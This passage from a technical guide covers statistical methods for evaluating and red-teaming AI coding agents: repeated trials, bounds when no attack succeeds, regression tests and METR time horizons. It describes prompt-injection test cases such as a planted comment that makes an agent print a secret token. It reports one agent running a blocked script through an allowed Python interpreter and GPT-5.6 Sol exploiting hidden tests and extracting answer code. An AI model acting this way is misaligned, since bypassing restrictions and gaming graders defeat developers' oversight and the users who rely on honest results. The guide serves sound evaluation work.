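An agent that passed a task in every trial may still fail it later. If its true success rate on a task is 90%, it has a 59% chance of passing all five trials. Some of the 15 steady points in AgentLens, and some of Sonnet's 12 tasks, would probably fail with enough further trials.

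A related problem affects published scores that rest on one run. Some recorded passes are lucky, and those tasks tend to do worse when repeated. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Sediqin and colleagues treated the earliest of five runs as the recorded one for each of five recent configurations. Of the 180 passes in those recorded runs, 68 were on tasks that the same configuration failed in at least one of its other runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figure was 21 of 43, so the problem hasn't disappeared with newer models.

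pass^k can also reveal changes that pass@k hides. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, ran tasks three times each and then injected errors such as timeouts into the tools. pass@3 stayed fairly stable, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. The agents could still do the work under these conditions, just less dependably.

Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model before and after additional training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose in all five areas tested. In banking support, for example, it rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. But pass@20, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts, barely changed. The training seems to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes, without enabling it to do many new ones.

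### More trials or more tasks

A suite's average can be off for two reasons. The agent may have been lucky or unlucky in the trials, which is variance within tasks. The suite may also contain easier or harder tasks than the work it is supposed to represent, which is variance between tasks. For M tasks with N trials each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average as

variance of the average = B / M + W / (N × M)

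B is the variance of the true success rate across tasks. W is the variance of a single trial within a task, p(1 − p), averaged over the tasks. Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding trials per task reduces only the second.

In one example with 20 simulated tasks, success rates vary evenly between 0 and 100%, and each task is run 20 times. The correct standard error of the average success rate is 7.3 percentage points. A tester who treats the 400 trials as separate tasks would get 2.5 points and be far too confident in the average. Running more trials of the same 20 tasks would keep shrinking the incorrect figure, but the correct one would stay near 7.3 points.

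For Sonnet's 87 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues estimated 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, on scores from 0 to 1. In the formula, these values give the following standard errors:

| Design | Total trials | Error for these particular tasks | Error for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 tasks, one trial each | 87 | 2.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 87 tasks, five trials each | 435 | 1.0 points | 4.2 points |
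| 435 tasks, one trial each | 435 | 1.0 points | 2.1 points |

If the tester only wants to know how the agent does on these 87 tasks, for instance to compare it with the next version, repeating them is enough. If the tester wants to predict how it will do on other work of the same kind, four extra trials per task barely help, and adding new tasks helps much more. With only one trial per task, however, the tester can't tell flaky tasks from hard ones or estimate pass^k.

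Repeated trials are more valuable in AgentLens, where the published counts give a variance of about 0.13 within test points and 0.07 between them. The formula also assumes that the tasks are an independent random sample, but the AgentLens points come in pairs that share a scenario, so they carry less information than 32 unrelated tasks would. If a suite's mix of work is unrepresentative, more trials or more tasks with the same mix won't correct it.

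Trials can also share conditions that the tester doesn't control. Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet through two separate campaigns with the same configuration. In the first, 25.3% of the 87 tasks gave inconsistent results over five runs. In the second, which used 50 of those tasks, 46.0% did, or about 23 tasks instead of the expected 13. One possible cause is a change between the campaigns, such as in the load on the model's servers. Five trials run in the same hour might all share such effects, so spreading trials over several days would reveal them.

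### When no attack succeeds

Successful attacks are often rare, and ten trials give little information about rare events. In the token example, three leaks in ten trials are compatible with a true leak rate between 7% and 65%. Even if the token had never leaked in those ten trials, the true rate could still be high.

The reason is that an agent with a leak rate p has a chance of (1 − p)^n of getting through n trials without a leak. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

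upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials without a leak | Leak rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Statistical software can hide the uncertainty that remains when no run succeeds. The usual standard error formula uses the observed rate in place of the true one, so it returns exactly zero when there are no successes. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a standard error of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

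Only trials in which the agent encountered the attack count toward n. The bound also holds only if the oracle catches every leak. If it catches only 90%, 300 clean trials support a bound of about 1.1%. If one leak occurs, the tester needs about 470 trials in total to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

Running 300 trials of every attack is expensive. A tester can learn more from fewer trials by counting attempted leaks as well as successful ones, because attempts are more frequent and show up sooner. If the agent never tries to leak anything in 100 trials, that is better evidence that it resists the attack than 100 trials in which it tried but the build service happened to lose the log.

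When the trials cover several attacks, the upper bound also depends on which success rate is being estimated. Trajectory Labs got no successes in 720 attempts, running 72 scenarios ten times each. For the average success rate across those scenarios, the upper bound is 0.4%. For any one scenario, it is still 26%, because a scenario that works a quarter of the time has a 6% chance of failing all ten trials. For new scenarios of the same kind, the sample size is 72. Even if ten trials were enough to expose any weak spot, up to 4% of similar scenarios could still work.

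Some attacks succeed by making the agent fail at its own task, and measuring their effect requires a precise success rate for the agent when it isn't under attack. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) copied a customer-support agent's session at several points and let it continue from each, with and without hostile changes. At the worst point, the agent succeeded 37.5% of the time without an attack. With the framework's default of eight continuations, that would be three successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. An attack that lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

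### Risk over many attempts

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once in k attempts, which is what pass@k measures, while the defender must resist all k, the equivalent of pass^k. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

That figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose the attack always works on one project in 50, perhaps because of how its build is configured, and never on the others. The average success rate is still 2%. An attacker who tries 50 times on the same randomly chosen project has only a 2% chance of ever succeeding, because every attempt on that project has the same result. An attacker who tries once on each of 50 randomly chosen projects again has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

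Intermediate cases give intermediate results. If the attack has a 4% chance on half of all projects and no chance on the rest, 50 attempts on one randomly chosen project have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. As long as the attacker learns nothing between attempts, differences between targets can only lower the chance of success against a single target for a given average success rate.

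Adaptive attackers learn from refusals, which can raise the risk well above 64%. One success can also make the next more likely, for example by leaving a false record in the agent's memory. But an alert after the first suspicious action can end the series early.

A tester can repeat each scenario to see whether successful attacks are spread across many scenarios or concentrated in a few. Six leaks in 300 trials give an overall rate of 2% whether they come from six scenarios or one. If they all come from one, that rate describes none of the scenarios well, and the developer has a specific weakness to fix.

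### Reliability beyond the success rate

Success rates don't cover everything people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and resources used over repeated trials |
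| Robustness | The success rate before and after tool faults, changed data formats, or a reworded request |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success, measured in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. A task that always passes scores 1, a task that passes in four of five trials scores 0.36, and a task that passes half the time scores 0. With few trials, the metric overstates consistency. A task with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average over five trials, because five trials can't split evenly and often split very unevenly.

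The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

The study covered 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as looking things up on the web. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times.

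Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model can approach a task in more ways.

Most models handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but surprisingly, many had more trouble when the same request was phrased differently. This matters for red-teaming because users' wording varies more than a tester's, and an agent that ignores a hostile comment under one phrasing of the task might not ignore it under another.

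Newer models also stated their confidence more accurately. But on GAIA they weren't noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse. A developer who reviews only work the agent is unsure about would still miss many failures. Part of the apparent overconfidence in such tests comes from the benchmark. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved, because wrong answer keys had caused confident, correct work to be graded as failure.

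Neither benchmark tests coding, and each model ran in only one agent harness per benchmark. The temperature was 0 for models that allowed it. Rabanser and colleagues also leave out adversarial attacks, so high scores on these metrics don't show that an agent resists injections.

A more basic objection is that consistency is worth little without correctness. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, and if it also reports zero confidence every time, it gets a perfect score for predictability. This follows from the design of the metrics, which are meant to be independent of the success rate, but it means that nobody should choose an agent on the reliability score alone.

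The metrics are more useful for comparing agents with similar success rates. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to debug and to deploy with safeguards than one whose failures change from run to run. The two imaginary suites illustrate the difference, since both average 80% but their outcome consistency is 0.36 and 1. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be helpful if a developer reads every change, but it may be unacceptable if it works alone.

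Pass^k is the better single measure of consistency and correctness combined, since a task that always fails adds nothing to the score. Testers should decide what counts as success before applying either measure to attacks. An agent that prints the token whenever a comment tells it to is perfectly consistent, and one trial is enough to catch it. If the agent prints the token only once in 100 trials, it does far less damage per job, but a tester who runs ten trials will miss the leak about 90% of the time.

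## Comparing versions and settings, and testing for regressions

In the token example, the agent leaked the token in three of ten trials. Suppose a new version leaks it in one of ten. The new version may be safer, but two batches of the same version could easily differ by that much. A stricter approval setting or more memory in the second batch could also explain the difference. To credit the new version with the improvement, the tester has to change only the version between batches.

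### What to pin

A tester who compares two versions should fix and record:

- the exact model version and its settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort;
- the version of the agent harness, with its system prompt, tool definitions and instruction files;
- permissions, approval mode and sandbox rules;
- the container image, including the repository and the planted attack;
- limits on time, tokens, memory and processor use;
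- the oracle.

Memory and processor limits can change benchmark scores and are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model and agent harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 while changing only the resources available to each container. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the additional resources mainly prevented crashes, and score changes stayed within the noise. Beyond that, agents could use previously impossible approaches, such as installing large libraries. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory added only 1.54 points.

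The oracle can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and used a less restrictive agent harness. Because these changes were made together, the two scores don't show how much each change contributed.

A tester who uses a hosted model can't hold everything constant, because the provider controls the hardware and serving software and may update the model without changing its name. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though it hasn't measured the effect. The best remedy is to run the two versions being compared during the same days, in random order, instead of comparing new results with last month's. Any drift then affects both versions about equally. This doesn't work if the provider has already withdrawn the old model.

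Default settings can be hard to determine too. Zhu and colleagues examined ten security mechanisms in 40 agent harnesses and confirmed 205 implementations, of which 109 were off by default. They couldn't determine the status in 69 of the 130 cases involving closed-source products. A tester should therefore set each mechanism explicitly where the product allows it.

### Switching security mechanisms on and off

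Zhu and colleagues built HarnessSecurity-Bench to measure what each mechanism does. Its 23 coding tasks combine legitimate requests with planted hazards, such as a maintenance guide that presents deleting a job queue as a necessary step. The team ran the tasks in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, all with the same model, GLM-5.2.

Each mechanism had its own two to four tasks. Where a product allowed both settings, the team ran each task ten times with the mechanism on and ten times with it off, keeping the other security settings fixed. The benchmark had 2,500 trials. The table includes only agent harnesses that the team tested both ways, and its rates are shares of individual checks passed, not shares of trials.

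| Mechanism | Agent harnesses | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval (skips confirmation prompts) | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
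| Limits on file paths | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Project trust (ignores settings from untrusted repositories) | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Auto-approval is the only one of the nine that removes a protection when it is on. When it was off, a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the permission requests in place of a user. The 29.2% therefore depends on that model's judgment, and a tired or careful person might produce a very different figure. The percentage also varied by agent, from 0% in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex CLI.

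Network isolation lowered utility by 24.5 points because some tasks needed the network. Of the 162 utility checks lost, 161 required network interactions, while the results of checks on local code hardly changed. In one task, the agent had to install a package that secretly sent data to the attacker. Blocking the connection prevented both the theft and the installation.

Blocking an attack can also raise utility. With a list of forbidden commands, some agents no longer copied a signing key into their reports, so the reports met the user's requirements.

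Some averages hide large differences between products. Limits on file paths reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. The average of 46.9% describes none of the four products well. For project trust, the whole loss of utility came from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in a folder marked as untrusted. In the other four products, utility stayed at 100% and attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

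Agents could also get around some restrictions. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked a harmful script that wasn't on the list of allowed commands, but the agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the list. The agent passed every utility check, and the attack also succeeded on every attack check. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without the script.

The biggest limitation is that the tests used only one model. Claude Code and Codex CLI normally run their makers' own models, which may resist more of these attacks without the mechanisms being tested. Each mechanism would then have fewer attacks left to stop, so its measured effect would be smaller. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that both the attack rates and the differences could change with another model. The rows also can't be ranked against each other, because each mechanism faced different tasks and attacks.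 The result for the injection filter is especially weak, because it comes from one product and a difference of two checks out of 60.

### Separating the model from the agent harness

HarnessSecurity-Bench holds the model constant to study the agent harness. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of penetration testing, varies the model and the harness one at a time. It used 104 web applications with deliberate security flaws, and the agent had to break into each one and retrieve hidden text.

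When all three agent harnesses ran GPT-5, Codex solved 70 of the 104 tasks in its first pass, 13 more than OpenCode and 12 more than Pi. The harness made a substantial difference, although Codex may have had an advantage because OpenAI designed it for its own models. In Codex, the average success rate rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The newer models also had higher spending limits, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks within the original limit of $0.75.

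The study then compared plain Codex with specialized systems. MAPTA, which divides the work among several agents and validates their findings, had a published score of 76.9% with GPT-5, 9.6 points more than plain Codex. PentestGPT V2, which adds a planner and a search over possible attacks, led plain Codex by about 5 points with GPT-5.2. These gaps are rough estimates because the study took both systems' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning them. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt reduced the number of tasks it solved in both versions tested.

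The effect of an agent harness can also depend on the size of the model's context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two harness configurations using a model with a very small window. One kept every tool result in full and solved 43 of 169 tasks. The other shortened old results and intervened when the agent repeated itself, and it solved 72. With a window about 13 times as large, the two configurations performed similarly.

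If a release changes both the model and the agent harness, the tester should run all four combinations of old and new. Leaks may increase only when the new model runs in the new harness, for instance because the model follows a new line in the system prompt too literally. Comparing only the old pair with the new pair would not show whether the model, the harness or the combination caused the increase.

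### Agent regressions and code regressions

A code regression is a fault the agent introduces into the program it edits. If the agent fixes a bug but breaks a login test that used to pass, one trial is enough to show the regression. An agent regression occurs when a new version of the agent does worse than the old one on the same tests. If an update makes the agent break working tests in 6% of trials instead of 2%, the increase in code regressions is an agent regression.

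Agent regressions involve rates, so one failed trial can't establish them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines a regression as

p_new < p_base − δ

where p_base and p_new are the old and new success rates and δ is the largest decline the team will tolerate. The verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive, and inconclusive means that the team needs more trials. A team might accept a δ of three points for ordinary bug fixes. For leaked credentials it may want to accept no decline at all, but no finite number of trials can rule out a very small one.

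Anthropic recommends keeping regression tests separate from capability tests. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement. Regression tests should pass nearly every time, so that a decline is noticeable. Once an agent reliably passes a capability test, the test can move to the regression suite.

### Making a found attack permanent

When an attack succeeds, the tester saves the hostile text, its location, the repository, the agent's settings and the oracle. The tester then repeats the case on the vulnerable version to measure how often the attack works. If it works 30% of the time, a single trial after a fix that did nothing would still look safe 70% of the time.

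Each attack also needs a harmless counterpart. For the token example, this could be a maintainer's comment asking the agent to print the build's version number. A new version that ignores all comments would resist the attack but fail the counterpart.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running such a suite automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start for a suite, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects.

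Some regression tests don't need to call the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records a failed run, then replays chosen parts of it and executes the rest with new code. In the token example, a test could replay the model's command to print the token and check that the updated agent harness blocks it. For six recorded failures, such tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code and on harmless changes. The demonstration was small and used simulated models. The method can't show whether a new model would still issue the command, because the command comes from the recording.

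A frozen test suite becomes less informative as developers fix the failures it exposes, so each release also needs new attacks from an adaptive attacker. For a fair comparison, that attacker should get the same number of attempts against the old and new versions.

### A paired comparison

Suppose a suite has 100 attacks, and each version faces each attack once. The old version resists 90 and the new one 84.

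| | New version resists | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version resists** | 83 | 7 |
| **Old version fails** | 1 | 9 |

Both versions faced the same attacks, and the 92 attacks with the same result on both don't favor either version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends comparing results item by item for this reason. An ordinary test for two proportions instead treats the results as coming from 200 unrelated attacks. It gives a p-value of about 0.2, meaning that two equally safe versions would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

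The exact McNemar test, which *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses for similar pass-or-fail data, counts only the cases where the versions disagree. Here there are eight. If the versions were equally safe, each of the eight would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to one, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(8, 0) + C(8, 1)] / 2^8 = 18/256 ≈ 0.07

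The paired test gives stronger evidence of a regression from the same trials, but its p-value is still above the usual 0.05 threshold. A team that cares only about declines could use a one-sided test, which gives a p-value of 0.035, provided it chose that test before seeing the results.

The release team should hold the release rather than treat a p-value of 0.07 as permission to ship. It should read the transcripts of the eight changed cases to look for crashes and oracle errors. If any of the seven new failures is a real leak of a production credential, the team should fix it regardless of the p-value.

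The team should then run fresh trials of all 100 cases on both versions. Retesting only the seven failures on the new version would bias the result in its favor, because some of them probably failed by bad luck and would pass the second time. *Baselines Before Architecture* shows how often results change between identical runs. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, but only 59 tasks both times. Eleven tasks went from solved to unsolved, and another eleven went from unsolved to solved.

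The McNemar test accounts for this randomness, since random changes should go equally often in both directions, but it can't show which of the seven failures are real. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that the test doesn't measure how much results would differ between repeated runs, and therefore repeats part of its experiment.

Adding new cases would also help. If another 100 cases also split seven to one, the total would be 14 to 2 and the p-value would be 0.004.

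If all seven new failures use the same wording in different repositories, they may reflect one weakness, and counting them as seven independent results overstates the evidence. When Lewis averaged the results within each repository and corrected for multiple tests, the increase from 43 to 72 solved tasks was no longer significant. *CASPER* (2026) considers a proposal to judge regressions by groups of related cases, because single cases are too noisy and an overall score can hide a local decline.

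### How many trials a comparison needs

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate on one scenario takes about 100 trials, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. That is about right if the tester already knows that the old version's success rate is 90%. If the tester has to measure both versions, each version needs a little over 200 trials. Even at 100 trials per scenario, a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 trials, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per trial.

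A sequential test can reduce this by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Bhardwaj adapts a standard method, the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the old version passes 90% of the time, and the tester wants to detect a decline to 80%. The tester keeps a ratio that shows how much better the lower rate explains the results so far:

1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. Each pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. Each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.
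3. If the ratio reaches 0.9/0.05 = 18, the tester stops and reports a regression.
4. If it falls to 0.1/0.95 = 0.105, the tester stops and reports no regression of that size.

Five failures or 20 passes in a row would end the test. The limits in steps 3 and 4 account for checking after every trial. Running an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 would push the false-alarm rate far above 5%.

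In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method used 78% fewer trials. The experiments' 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, so the agents' work must have been much simpler than a typical coding session. The reduction in trials also depends on how large the decline is. *AgentAssay* also compares patterns of behavior, such as which tools the agent uses. This comparison detected 86% of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none, though a change in behavior isn't necessarily a decline.

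### False alarms

Suppose a test suite has 100 cases, each with a 1% chance of failing at random, and any failure blocks a release. The suite will block a release 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% of the time even when the agent hasn't changed.

Teams usually respond by rerunning failures or setting a threshold. The table compares several rules for this suite. The last two columns assume that one attack has become more effective and the other 99 cases are unchanged.

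| Rule for turning red | Trials, roughly | Red with no change | Red if one attack now always works | Red if one attack now works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any case fails | 100 | 63% | 100% | 70% |
| A failed case fails again when rerun once | 101 | 1% | 100% | 5% |
| At least four cases fail | 100 | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| A failed case fails at least twice in ten reruns | 110 | 0.4% | 100% | 13% |
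| Any case fails at least three of ten trials | 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 33% |

The first rule is nearly useless because the suite fails so often even without a regression that people will start to ignore it. A single rerun removes most false alarms but also hides attacks that work only some of the time. The threshold of four failures misses even an attack that now always works, because one additional failure rarely brings the total to four. A threshold is better suited to ordinary tasks, where the average matters more than any single case.

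None of these rules reliably catches the attack that works 20% of the time. A practical compromise is to check every change with a rule that needs few trials, and to run many trials of the most serious attacks before a release.

Flaky tests also make regressions hard to identify in ordinary software. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a finding from Google that 84% of tests that went from passing to failing did so because of flakiness rather than a code change. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 52,610 builds that developers had rerun and found that 35,634 were flaky. Of these, 10,406 needed more than one rerun before the result changed, so a single rerun would have misclassified 29% of the flaky builds as persistent failures. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) describes the same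 bias toward classifying flaky failures as persistent when teams limit the number of reruns.

Software teams often quarantine flaky tests, so the tests still run but can't block a release. In a red-team suite, this is appropriate only when the environment causes the failures, for example when a build server times out. A flaky attack case may be an attack that works some of the time. The team should keep that case active and compare its success rate with the old version's. If a canary really appears in the log, the agent can leak, even if a rerun shows no leak. Rerunning the case only helps the team decide whether the update made leaks more likely.

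### A regression that the tests missed

In spring 2026, some users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. At first, the company's tests didn't reproduce the problems.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower quality and much faster responses for most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the drop in quality but misjudged how users would feel about it. It reversed the change on 7 April.

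An update on 26 March was supposed to delete old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle. A test harness that starts every trial from a fresh session would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them existed only on internal servers. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

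On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages, after several weeks of testing had found no regression. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests to measure their effects. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop in one test out of many could be chance, but that is less likely when two models show it. Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April.

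Such a small decline is hard to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a spread of about 1.5 points between runs. At that level, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 3-point drop could easily be noise. Averaging four runs of each version reduces this to about 1.1 points, and the drop would stand out if the suite includes the kind of work that the change affects.

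Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might reduce quality also get a longer trial period and a gradual release, which limits the number of affected users if the tests miss something again.

### Keeping the suite useful

An attack case can keep passing after it has stopped testing the model, for example because a redesign prevents planted tool descriptions from reaching the model. The tester should keep such a case as a check on the new design and add another that delivers the same instruction a different way.

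Changes to the suite also affect comparisons. After correcting an oracle, the tester should rescore the stored results of earlier agent versions, or rerun those versions if the record lacks the evidence for rescoring. Otherwise, a stricter oracle will look like a regression in the agent. The tester should also run new cases on the old version and give the suite its own version number.

A single overall score is little help in finding the cause of a change. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who see a benchmark score move by a few points and don't know why, and it recommends adding tests of specific behaviors. For the token example, these tests could check whether the agent reads the issue, tries to print a secret, and reports the suspicious comment to the user. If the leak rate rises, the results would show which of these behaviors changed.

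This work needs an owner. Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team run the shared test infrastructure while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks. For a red-team suite, the owner should also review every quarantined case by a fixed date, because a case that can't block a release is easy to forget.

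## Measuring the reliability of long unattended work

Most of the trials described so far give the agent one task in a fresh environment. A developer who leaves an agent alone overnight also needs to know how long a task it can finish, and whether it stays reliable when each task builds on the last. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the first with the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how well ten models handle chains of 20 dependent requests.

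### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's value instead.
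2. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, within a limit on time and tokens. A program scores each attempt, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results: log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t). Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.
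4. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, where log₂(t) = α/β. For the 80% horizon, log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, so their ratio depends only on β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.7.

The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent can work. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The person is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so a regular member of the team might need much less time.

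A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

The time a human needs for a task is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

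### The latest values, and a suite that is too easy

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger task suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours.

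The interval is so wide because the suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, but only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. For an agent that solves nearly all the shorter tasks, the estimate depends heavily on those five. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

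METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about one work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand and come without uncertainty intervals. Models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

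### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same agent harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

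The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure gives the figure that matters most to a developer, because a task that the agent cheated on isn't done. This figure may understate the model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives a figure that depends on the grader's weaknesses as well as the agent's skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

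METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. Anyone who publishes a horizon should say how they scored cheating, how many attempts they flagged, and how much the result changes under the other scoring rules.

### A constant failure rate

A developer who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time can't do much with a 50% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple conversion. Suppose that in every minute of human work, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake, however far it has already come. Its chance of getting through a task of t minutes is then

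S(t) = e^(−λt)

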